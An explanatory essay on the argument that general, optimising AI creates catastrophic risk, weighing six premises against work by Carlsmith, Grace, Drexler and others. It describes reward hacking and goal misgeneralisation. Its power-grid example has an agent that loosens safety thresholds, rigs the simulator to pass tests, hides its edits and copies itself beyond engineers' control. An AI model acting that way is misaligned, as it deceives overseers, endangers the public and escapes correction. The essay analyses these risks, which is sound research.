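# The argument that general, optimising AI put to more and more valuable work creates catastrophic risk

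## The argument and its six premises

The argument that general, optimising artificial intelligence (AI) creates catastrophic risk concerns AI systems that become capable enough to take over much of the world's paid work and then pursue something other than what people want. Unlike most fears about machines, it is not about machines breaking down. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated versions of it since the 2000s, and regulators have since taken an interest. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that need assessment. Catastrophic risk here has the meaning given by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence*: "globally devastating harm or threats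 to human existence, autonomy or potential".

The argument starts with companies trying to build AI systems that can do almost any kind of work. The more such a system does, the more it earns for its owner, so owners will give it larger and more consequential tasks. Many of these tasks have no fixed recipe, so the systems that do them well will be those that predict where different actions would lead and pick the action whose predicted result scores best on some measure. Nobody knows how to write down a measure that captures everything people care about, so a capable system will sometimes score well in ways that are bad for its owners. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any aim, so the system also has reason to acquire them and to prevent interference. If people do not notice in time, they may lose the ability to put things right.

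### The basic concepts

A general system can do many different kinds of task, including ones its makers did not build it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" in much the same sense, for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. A chatbot that writes letters, computer code and contract summaries is general, but a program that only plays chess is not.

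An optimising system selects actions because it predicts that they will score well on some measure of results. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls nearly the same thing "agentic planning", in which the system uses a model of the world to predict what its actions would lead to. Carlsmith's standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Pulling a hand off a hot stove does not count, and neither does a thermostat. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan moves, does count, although its plans never reach beyond the game.

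Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put the idea in mathematical form. A policy π is a way of acting. The environment fixes the probability ρ(o | π) that policy π leads to outcome o, and a reward function r gives every outcome a number. The optimising system picks the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the highest value of

Σ ρ(o | π) × r(o),

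where the sum runs over all outcomes o. The formula has no term for how an outcome comes about. Two policies with the same outcomes get the same mark, even if one is honest work and the other is a trick. Marklund and colleagues call reward functions of this kind consequentialist. They contrast them with deontological ones, which judge the actions themselves, as when training rewards a system for doing what a human expert did.

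Reinforcement learning is the training method that matters most here. The system attempts a task without being told how to do it, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program such as a set of software tests, or a second AI model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Whatever the grader measures is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the designers want. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. An agent need not be an optimising system, since it could work through a long checklist without predicting anything.

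### What people want, what training scores, and what the system pursues

Discussions of AI risk often conflate three things, any two of which can differ: what people want from a system, the score the grader assigns in training, and the goal the trained system ends up with.

The score can differ from what people want. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, and it steered the boat in circles to keep collecting them. The mismatch between the reward and the designers' goal is called reward misspecification. The circling is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the intended task. Such flaws can arise even when designers are careful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that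 reward functions often mix people's ends with their beliefs about the means to those ends. For example, a hospital might reward short waiting lists because they usually go with healthy patients. In the paper's simple mathematical example, even a slight mixture of this kind leads to severely bad results once a system optimises the reward.

A system can also learn a goal that differs from the score used to train it, even when the score is faultless. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right. Bales and colleagues describe another experiment, in which a system learned to collect virtual apples while monsters attacked it. It also learned to collect shields, which helped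 against the monsters, and it kept collecting them in places that had no monsters. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation, where behaviour that fits the situations in training goes wrong in new ones.

The trained system may also pursue the grader's approval itself. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model may skip difficult software tests out of narrow habit, without reasoning about the grader, whereas a reward-seeking model may behave impeccably for as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

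Systems with different goals can look exactly alike during training, so a high score does not show whether a system pursues what its designers want, the score itself, or something that happened to correlate with the score. Even a score that fully captured what the designers want could produce a system with a different goal. But training on a crude score might also produce a system whose aims are closer to the designers' wishes than the score was.

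### The premises and how they depend on one another

The argument has six premises:

1. The capability premise: developers will build general systems able to do most valuable work.
2. The deployment premise: there will be strong incentives to use such systems for more and more valuable work.
3. The optimisation premise: systems that do this work well will be optimising systems.
4. The mismatch premise: what these systems pursue will differ from what people want.
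5. The power premise: pursuing the wrong thing will lead capable systems to gain resources and resist correction, to a catastrophic degree.
6. The correction premise: people will not notice and fix the problem before the harm is irreversible.

Each premise takes the earlier ones as given. The deployment premise presupposes the capability premise, because nobody has an incentive to use a system that does not exist. The optimisation premise is about the work that people will have an incentive to give to AI. Translation or sorting proteins may need no planning, and if most of the work companies gave to AI were like translation, the premise could fail however capable the systems were.

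The optimisation premise also needs care because reinforcement learning is a process of optimisation that need not produce a system that itself optimises. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own work, noting that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly optimise anything when it is in use. Whether such a system still behaves as if it were optimising is an open question.

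The mismatch premise is about a system's aims, so it does not apply to a system that pursues nothing, even though such a system can make mistakes. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that trades shares and loses its owner's money because it misjudged a price. Its behaviour is unintended, but it had the right aim and lacked only competence. Misaligned behaviour, in his usage, is both unintended and competent, "less like a nuclear plant melting down" than like a heat-seeking missile that follows the wrong target. The difference matters because a more capable system tends to make fewer mistakes but is more dangerous if its aim is wrong.

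The power premise adds instrumental convergence, the claim that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. As Bales and colleagues point out, a system that proves mathematical theorems could use money to pay for more computing, and so could a system that does nearly anything else. Instrumental convergence by itself only gives a system a reason to seek power. Whether the system succeeds depends on its capability and on how much power its owners have already given it, so the power premise relies on the capability and deployment premises. The correction premise relies on them too. A company that can switch off a system running one department will hesitate to switch off one that runs every department, and a system that resists correction is even harder to switch off.

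### A coding agent on the power grid

An example from Marklund and colleagues, with some additions, can illustrate the whole argument. A utility company uses software to run an electricity grid and acquires a coding agent to develop and maintain that software.

The agent has to be capable before it can be dangerous. If it did nothing, the grid would run as before. Random changes would also do little harm, because writing a change that the engineers accept takes real skill. If AI never gets past this level, the capability premise is false, the utility keeps its programmers, and the scenario doesn't happen.

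Suppose the agent is skilled. At first the engineers read every change it makes. But it is faster and cheaper than they are, and its changes work, so the utility gives it the alarm system, then the code that balances supply and demand, then permission to put changes into operation overnight. A utility without a strong incentive to do this would keep the agent as an adviser, and even its worst idea would only be a suggestion to an engineer.

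The utility scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. An optimising agent looks for whatever brings the outage count down. Most outages turn out to be protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This example depends on the optimisation premise, because an agent that only wrote code the way the utility's engineers always had would have no tendency to search for this route. Its errors would be the kind that engineers make and know how to look for.

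Suppose the agent optimises, but its training has given it the goal of a safe and steady supply despite the crude score. It leaves the thresholds alone and reports worn equipment. The mismatch premise is then false, and the agent's skill is a benefit. If the agent instead pursues the outage count, the grid loses its protection, and one bad surge can black out a region.

Marklund and colleagues' example ends with a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Such a blackout could kill many people and requires no power-seeking, but a society can recover from it. Carlsmith has his own electrical grid example, in which a system should supply two towns but supplies only one during certain storms because of a fault in its objectives. It does not hack into other computers to improve its calculations, and it does not resist when people take it off the grid. He counts the system as misaligned and possibly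 very harmful, but not as a threat to humanity's whole future.

The coding agent would have to do more than cause a blackout to bring about a catastrophe in the full sense. If engineers restored the old thresholds, the outage count would rise again. An agent that predicts this has reason to hide its edits, keep its access, and copy itself onto machines the engineers do not control. Control of one utility would still not be enough for a global catastrophe, so the power premise requires either many such systems, in banks and armies as well as utilities, or one whose reach keeps growing. If the premise is false, the engineers revoke the agent's access the morning after the blackout and rebuild.

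They might also catch the problem earlier. A reviewer may notice the new thresholds, or a small fire at a substation may lead to an inquiry, after which the utility forbids changes to the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can typically patch a score against any particular failure once they have identified it. But they worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand, and they prove this under stated conditions. The correction premise therefore depends on whether the early failures are small and visible, and on whether people learn from them faster than they extend the agent's duties. If both are true, the utility would correct the problem before it caused serious harm.

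### Two earlier versions of the argument

Carlsmith's report is probably the most careful statement of the argument, and it too has six premises, each conditional on those before it. All six concern the period up to 2070.

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world. And those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.
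2. "There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems."
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway".
4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which problems with their objectives lead them to seek power with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
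5. Some of this power-seeking will scale to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity.
6. "This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe."

Grace (2022) divides the argument into only three parts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. If the systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they aim at will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. And if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually accumulate power and resources until they control what happens. Grace wrote the outline to list the gaps in it. A later version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, of which Grace is the main author, makes explicit the assumptions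 that humanity will develop superhuman AI and that nobody will take further special action against the risk.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Premise 1, with a lower bar | An assumption |
| Deployment | Premise 2 | One reason for the goal-directedness part |
| Optimisation | Premises 1 and 2 | The goal-directedness part |
| Mismatch | Premise 3 | The bad-goals part |
| Power | Premises 3, 4 and 5 | The bad-goals and bad-future parts |
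| Correction | Within premises 4 and 5 | Within the bad-future part; the later version assumes no special action |

The versions differ in substance as well as arrangement. Carlsmith does not require generality, so a collection of narrow programs would qualify as an APS system if together they planned and acted with enough skill. He requires the system to perform only "some set of tasks" that confers power, which is a lower bar than "most valuable work". He also requires the system to understand its strategic position. The optimisation premise lacks this requirement, but the power premise implicitly depends on it, because a system cannot seek power that its model of the world does not represent. His last premise is a value judgement, so it allows for someone who agrees that AI will displace humanity but does not think this a catastrophe.

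Grace's outline covers only briefly how widely people use these systems and whether they correct them, the two matters on which a company or a government has most influence. The explicit assumption of no special action is reasonable for someone deciding whether to make an effort, because they need to know what would happen without it. It also makes the conclusion of that version conditional on no such action being taken, so a person could accept every step and still expect things to go well because they think people will act.

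### What the argument does not need

There are several other reasons to worry about AI, and a person can accept any one of them without the rest. The most familiar is deliberate misuse. Someone might use AI to design weapons, attack infrastructure or run a police state, and the AI might do exactly what they wanted. In the power-grid story, by contrast, nobody wants to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues likewise put malicious use in one category of risk and loss of control in another, malfunctions. An ordinary software bug in a large automated project could also be disastrous without the AI pursuing a wrong aim.

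The six premises do not require an AI system to be a strict maximiser of a mathematical utility function or to improve its own intelligence very quickly. The oldest form of the worry starts from a superintelligent system that does both and takes control before anyone can respond. Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility maximisation and puts less weight than some writers on rapid self-improvement. Bales and colleagues treat rapid progress beyond human level as a separate argument, the Singularity Hypothesis, which, if true, would make the power and correction premises easier to defend. They also observe that the argument does not depend on AI systems being conscious.

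Two more worries would remain even if the mismatch premise were false. One is that no human is fit to hold absolute power, so an AI system that faithfully served its owner could still bring about a terrible future. The other, more general worry is that AI may change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and changes of that size deserve attention whether they are good or bad. The two most closely related arguments are narrower. One is that it is difficult to give a machine learning system any chosen goal, which supports the mismatch premise. The other is that firms or states that slow down for safety lose ground to competitors that do not, which supports the deployment premise and makes correction less likely.

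### Matters of degree

Each premise is a matter of degree. Systems can do more or less of the valuable work, and owners can hand over more or less of it. Systems can also optimise more or less strongly, and their aims can be closer to or further from what humans want. AI Impacts therefore describes the success of the argument as "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". The harm also varies in degree. Uuk and colleagues report a classification with three levels: deviation; bounded loss of control, which is severe but can be interrupted; and strict loss of control, which is severe and persistent, and is the only level that satisfies the correction premise.

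The conclusion is therefore a probability. Because each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, the probability of the whole is the product of six conditional probabilities:

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5).

Someone who assigns every premise a probability of 90 per cent and multiplies them gets about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each the product is about 26 per cent, and at 50 per cent each it is below 2 per cent. Modest disagreements about the premises therefore become large disagreements about the product. Carlsmith's estimate moved from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent within roughly a year. A person who judges each premise in isolation may well arrive at too low a figure, because the premises tend to be true together. For example, if AI systems already hide their edits from engineers, correction is more likely to come late. The product also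 covers only this one route to catastrophe. Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments in this field "as aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof".

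## Reasoning about whether valuable work needs optimising systems

The optimisation premise holds that systems which do valuable work well will choose their actions by their predicted results. For years people argued over it with very little data, mostly by thinking about what such work involves. One of the most explicit defences is *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies AI risk.

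### From hard tasks to persistent systems

Barnett and Gillen start with the kind of work to be done and infer what kind of system could do it. They call a task hard when only a tiny fraction of possible action sequences would succeed, people can specify it only by its outcome, and it demands a wide range of skills, some of which the system did not learn in training. Their main example is the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb in three years; others are the Human Genome Project and a cure for cancer. They count a system as doing such a task if it speeds up human researchers about thirty times, so that it does about 97 per cent of the work.

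Some valuable work has to be specified by its outcome because nobody knows the steps. A person can bake a cake by following exact instructions, or can be told only to "bake a cake" and work out the rest. Nobody can write exact instructions for curing cancer, but people can say that a successful treatment would remove all the cancer cells and leave the patient otherwise unharmed.

Projects also run into unforeseen obstacles, such as a researcher lacking a skill, a resource running short, or two camps disagreeing about which data are real. The right responses have little in common except that they still lead to the intended result. Designers could try to store a response to every obstacle in advance, but the store would soon become impossibly large. In a project with forty stages, each of which can go wrong in ten ways, there are 10⁴⁰ possible histories, and the best next move may depend on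 the history so far. The store would also lack responses to obstacles nobody had thought of. A system that represents the intended result, and searches for another route when something blocks the way, can handle both problems.

Barnett and Gillen call such a system approximately consequentialist, and they give a simple formal test. Let A stand for the system's actions, S for the later state of the world, and G for whether the system has met its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

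P(G | S, A) = P(G | S).

An observer who knows how the world turned out doesn't need to know what the system did to judge whether it succeeded. The same is true under Marklund and colleagues' reward functions. But whether a system obeyed a constraint such as "always act kindly" depends only on what it did and what happened soon afterwards.

Barnett and Gillen argue that simple constraints would not make such a system safe, because its search would get around them. If designers forbid false statements, a system looking for a way to persuade someone will find true statements that mislead. A better rule would forbid leaving the person with less accurate beliefs, but that rule is about an outcome. Barnett and Gillen do not rule out constraints that hold, but they think designers would be working against the system's search for creative routes, which will tend to find loopholes.

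Hard tasks also require learning. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which estimate difficult integrals by random sampling. A system with a comparable task would have to learn skills that nobody had when it was trained. People could decide what it should learn, but they would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the system's abilities, which takes time. If people must do a tenth of a project at their old speed, the whole project can go at most ten times faster. For a thirtyfold speedup, they could do at most about 3 per cent of the work. If people merely approve whatever learning the system proposes, it is effectively directing its own learning.

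The persistence that makes the system useful also makes it dangerous. A system that has got past a hundred obstacles will probably get past another similar one, and if its goal is wrong, people who try to stop it are also an obstacle. Barnett and Gillen expect the goal to be wrong because training scores only behaviour, and many combinations of goal and belief produce the same behaviour. They imagine a system that learns to solve puzzles and loses reward whenever it hacks the program that checks its solutions. Its designers hope it has learned not to cheat, but it may have learned only the false belief that cheating does not work. If it keeps learning, it may later correct that belief.

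Barnett and Gillen argue persuasively that overcoming unforeseen obstacles requires search, but their argument is weaker on how much valuable work this covers. In a footnote, they concede that some economically useful tasks, such as writing relatively simple code, lack some features of a hard task, and that AI systems can do these safely. The optimisation premise concerns most valuable work, and a good deal of paid work looks more like simple code than like the Manhattan Project. Their argument therefore supports the premise only if owners go on to hand over the hard tasks too, as the deployment premise predicts.

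Human obstacles also differ from laboratory ones, and overcoming a hundred obstacles suggests that a system will overcome the next only if the next is of the same kind. Barnett and Gillen mention a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but cannot get up after a fall. Likewise, long practice at rescuing failed experiments gives a system no practice at outwitting its supervisors. Perhaps any system able to invent new science would also understand its supervisors well enough to outwit them, but this is a guess about how skills carry over.

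### Many bounded services in place of one agent

Five years earlier, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) had accepted that AI could come to do every human task but denied that this required a single goal-pursuing system. His basic unit is the service, which *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". In the standard example, a translation system takes in a text, returns a translation, and stops. A superb translator might know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler adds that training it for both quality and efficiency will tend to remove any computation used for something else.

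Bounded services can add up to general ability because developing a new service is itself a task. If AI can take over human tasks one after another, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can take over AI research. When a customer asked for a new service, some systems would clarify the request, others would propose designs, and others would test the result and monitor it in use. No single service would need every skill, since the collection as a whole would be general. Drexler sees little commercial reason to build anything more ambitious, because a buyer who pays for a spacecraft design or a proved theorem gains nothing from a designer with open-ended purposes of its own.

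Drexler also discusses curing cancer, one of Barnett and Gillen's examples. He quotes a warning by Nate Soares, of the same institute as Barnett and Gillen, that a superintelligent system assigned to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that in medical research, different groups develop techniques, run experiments, model cells, review proposals and allocate money, while patients, doctors and regulators have a say in what happens to human beings. AI systems could take over the technical and managerial tasks one by one, without any of them needing "cure cancer" as its goal, and independent systems could criticise one another's plans. Human oversight is already part of the work, since the law requires it for clinical trials.

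Drexler applies the same reasoning to decisions at the top of an organisation. Armies and trading firms will hand missile defence and rapid trades to machines, because whoever reacts slowly loses. Strategic decisions allow more time, and their quality matters more than their speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, so leaders would lose little by making the final choice themselves, and he expects them to do so.

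Drexler disagrees with Barnett and Gillen most about what connects the services. Someone or something has to notice that a line of research has failed, decide what to try next and redistribute the work. If people do this, they may slow the project down. If an AI system does it, that system is steering a long project past unforeseen obstacles towards a result, and Barnett and Gillen's argument applies to it. Drexler proposes that a planning service return a set of options, with their costs and risks, and then stop. This works well when people can judge a plan much faster than they could make one. They can judge a bridge design or a computer-checked proof fairly quickly, but a ten-year research strategy may be nearly as hard to judge as to write.

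Drexler's services still involve optimisation. A design service that compares a million molecules and returns the one it predicts will bind best is an optimising system. Its measure of success covers only how well a molecule does one job, much as MuZero plans only within its game. Drexler disputes that optimising systems must have long horizons and a wide reach. The optimisation premise, as worded, can therefore be true in a world made up entirely of his services, but the power premise would still be doubtful there.

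Drexler acknowledges weak points in his argument. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, and services that feed into one another might together behave like an agent that nobody designed. Some people may deliberately build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and he thinks somebody will probably build general, self-improving agents unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that the world will by then have powerful services to help contain them. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that he says little about when people would want agents. This is a serious omission, because an owner who wants a system to make money without any supervision has an obvious reason to prefer an agent. Drexler has kept to his general view. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) traces common intuitions about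 intelligence to the fact that every earlier example came from biological evolution.

### Three routes back to agents

Even if AI development begins with services, it might end with agents. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah (2019) diagrammed the hypotheses that divide researchers and how a view on one bears on the others. A central question is whether the first AI to match people at almost all economically relevant mental work will behave like a single, unbounded, goal-directed agent. They separate several reasons to expect such an agent, which writers often conflate: agents may be more efficient, training may produce them by accident, and capable systems may converge on rational goal pursuit whatever their starting point.

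The efficiency argument depends on whether one integrated system outperforms a collection of modules with the same resources. Modules benefit from specialisation, but they lose efficiency when they have to pass information to one another, or when one pursues its own target at the expense of the whole, as a department in a firm may do. Human economies seem to favour modules, since almost nobody is self-sufficient, but people may specialise only because their brains are small, a limit computers need not share. Cottier and Shah also cite the success of end-to-end learning, in which one system learns a whole task from raw input to final output, as evidence for integration. Even if integrated agents are more efficient, companies could decide that the risk outweighs the gain, provided they recognise the risk and their competitors show the same restraint.

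Companies would have less choice if optimising systems arose by accident. This could happen through mesa-optimisation, in which an optimisation process produces a system that itself optimises. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced humans, who make their own plans and often pursue pleasure at the expense of reproduction. Barnett and Gillen's point about storage suggests how the same thing could happen in machine learning. When training presents more situations than a model can memorise answers to, a model that works out its answers will score better. A company that ordered only a service might then receive an optimising system without knowing it. Human evolution is only one precedent, however. It shows that an outer process can create an inner optimiser, but not how often training does so or how far the inner optimiser's aims would extend beyond the training task.

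The idea of convergence is the most ambitious and the least clear. Cottier and Shah credit the name "convergent rationality" to the researcher David Krueger, and they report confusion about whether it describes a real tendency in systems, a habit in how people describe them, or just the economic incentive again. People usually defend the idea with the coherence argument that a system with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards than it could, so it has a reason to make them consistent. If it finished doing so, it would be a rational maximiser.

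Grace gives a small example of how this might fail. A system prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict in how it treats oranges and pears, and resolves this by valuing them equally. It now rates bananas, oranges and pears equally, but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so it is just as inconsistent as before. Grace suspects that repairs like this are less common than real improvements, but does not know. The process also cannot begin unless a system examines and revises its own preferences. The argument therefore does not apply to a translation service that never does this, however inconsistent its outputs are.

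### The kind of goal-directedness that buyers pay for

Grace's main objection is that "goal-directed" can mean very different things. At one extreme, a utility maximiser always takes the action that scores best given its beliefs. It can use almost any resource, so it can conflict with people whose aims look compatible with its own. For example, red cubes could satisfy both someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube, but the two would conflict if they needed the same energy. No physical system can do enough computation to maximise exactly, so every real system falls short of this extreme, and Grace asks by how much.

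Grace describes a range of systems, with a thermostat near one end. Further along is a thermostat that also controls the windows intelligently, and near the far end is a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Many useful systems might sit well short of that extreme. Grace imagines one that keeps a house tidy by following a huge number of simple rules, such as "move north when in the hallway". It makes a tidy house much more likely, but it never looks for strange new ways to tidy and contains nothing that would lead it to improve itself.

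Owners want to name an objective and leave the planning to the machine, which creates commercial pressure for stronger goal pursuit. But if strong maximisers do harm whenever their objective is slightly wrong, owners will see small cases of that harm early and prefer milder systems. Grace notes that employers, too, often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She therefore expects the most profitable systems to fall somewhere in between. A system working to make Walmart profitable, for example, would forecast demand and plan strategy as a good manager does, and would never consider building nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains.

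Barnett and Gillen's answer to the house-tidying system is that its rules cover only what its designers foresaw, whereas developing a new drug requires a system that can search for strange new routes. Grace takes nearly the opposite view of science. She suggests that people with good tools may come close to matching agents on large, one-off tasks, because consulting a tool takes little time compared with the task itself. Agents would keep their advantage in fast exchanges. Who is right depends on how often the work needs a human decision. If a system can work for a month between decisions that take a person an hour, people hardly slow it down, but if it needs such a decision after every minute of work, it spends nearly all its time waiting for them.

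The claim that owners will prefer milder systems has a different weakness. Owners hold back because of harms that they notice and suffer themselves, but some harms fall on other people. Grace accepts this and expects the market to settle on more agency than would be best for society. Owners would also get no minor warnings from a system that behaves well whenever its behaviour affects its score.

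Defenders can also point out that there are many developers, and that a single group might build a system at the dangerous end of the range whatever the others do. But to cause a catastrophe, that system would have to prevail over everyone else and all their milder systems. It is unclear whether milder systems can plan far enough ahead to stop the dangerous one. If they can, they may be dangerous in some of the same ways.

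Grace objects more generally that we don't know how strong the pressure towards goal-directedness is, or how much goal-directedness would lead to disaster. Even if the pressure exists, it may not push systems past the danger point within any particular period. The objection is fair and applies to all three routes that Cottier and Shah distinguish.

### The parallel with corporations

Grace then applies the whole argument to corporations instead of AI systems. Corporations are goal-directed, because goal-directed ones earn more. Nobody knows how to give a corporation goals that capture everything people care about, and a firm that aimed only to raise revenue could do well for a time before it harmed society. Corporations can do things far beyond any individual's ability, and they seek power. By the argument's logic, they should be taking control of the future away from humanity. They do cause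 real problems, but few people consider them a threat to human survival, so the argument appears to prove too much.

The obvious replies are that corporations are made up of people, who can refuse orders, resign, or go to the police, and that a company cannot think much faster than its employees or copy its best engineer a thousand times overnight. A company is also less coherent than a single mind, since its departments pursue different goals. Grace anticipates such replies and answers that the argument must then mention these differences, because otherwise it applies equally to corporations and AI.

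The six premises partly meet this demand. The capability premise describes systems that do the work themselves, so a company that used them would depend less on staff who might refuse. The correction premise is directly about whether people could still step in. A bolder reply is to accept the parallel. Corporations are building advanced AI, so a person who had warned against them centuries ago might yet turn out to be right. This is weak evidence, because it assumes the AI risk it is meant to support.

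Corporations, if anything, support the optimisation premise, since competition selected organisations that pursue results across changing circumstances. But they also show that a somewhat wrong goal, great ability and strong commercial incentives can coexist for centuries without catastrophe, at least while the system pursuing the goal depends on human beings at every step. The argument therefore needs the power and correction premises to explain what changes when that dependence ends.

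### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) challenge the logic of the argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the standard version from two premises. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They are willing to grant both premises, but argue that both are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid.

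The singularity claim relies on general intelligence, meaning human intelligence and more of it, while the orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon hold that a general intelligence, unlike an instrumental one, can question the problem it is working on. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep asking what the problem now is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Likewise, an adult playing chess with a small child may see that winning is not the point.

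Müller and Cannon apply this to an imaginary, much improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, such a system realises that it could win by bribing its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never realises that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They argue that a system confined to the board would never think of bribery, and that a system able to think of bribery should also be able to question its goal. They conclude that no single notion of intelligence is both broad enough to produce the danger and narrow enough to exclude ethical reflection.

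Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad, but would not necessarily agree that it is. Greater intelligence makes a system less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon consists of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing everyone is bad is also false, other things being equal. If "bad" means "causes more suffering", the system can accept the claim and remain unmoved by it.

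Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal in place. Suppose a system whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, so it should nearly always keep its goal. He allows for exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy the system, but promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it took up ecosystem preservation, it would change its goal for the sake of the paperclips.

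This explanation fits a strict maximiser with one clear final goal. It fits the systems in the middle of Grace's range less well, because they may have no single standard by which to judge a change to their goals. Humans have no such standard, and they do revise their goals. Häggström attributes this to confusion about their final goals, but a trained AI system might be similarly confused. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute.

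The way out that Häggström takes most seriously is the Moral Realism Tall Order. It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any agent that does so will act on them. Philosophers contest all three. Even if all three hold, people might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour human survival. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of a world in which only the total amount of pleasure matters. A moral superintelligence there would have strong reason to convert all matter, including human beings, into something that feels pleasure more efficiently.

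The charge of equivocation does not apply to the six-premise version, because none of its premises uses the word "intelligence". Its two key terms, "general system" and "optimising system", both describe what a system does, and one system can be both. The argument also does not assume that AI would inevitably be beyond human control, which is something to establish under the power and correction premises. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious and perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly, which is close to the conclusion of the six premises.

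Part of their objection still casts doubt on the mismatch premise. A system that can do most valuable work can presumably reason about ethics, and that reasoning might bring its aims closer to what people want. It might also take them further away, as with Barnett and Gillen's puzzle-solver, which behaved well only while it held a false belief. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle which is more likely, because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk slide from that theoretical possibility to a claim about what is likely. The mismatch premise is a claim about what is likely, so it needs evidence about what training produces.

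Their question about how a game-playing program gets outside its game also remains a good one, and it supports Drexler. A system can be superhuman at a task without any tendency to act beyond it. The power premise requires systems with that tendency, which skill alone does not produce.

### What reasoning can settle

Some of these disputes are about logic, and argument alone can settle them. No finite list of prepared responses can cover obstacles nobody foresaw, so if AI systems do open-ended research without constant human direction, something among them must search for ways to reach a result. This does not imply that one system does all the searching, or that the search continues after the job is finished. Reasoning can also show that an argument is invalid or, as the example of corporations does, that a wrong goal is not sufficient for disaster.

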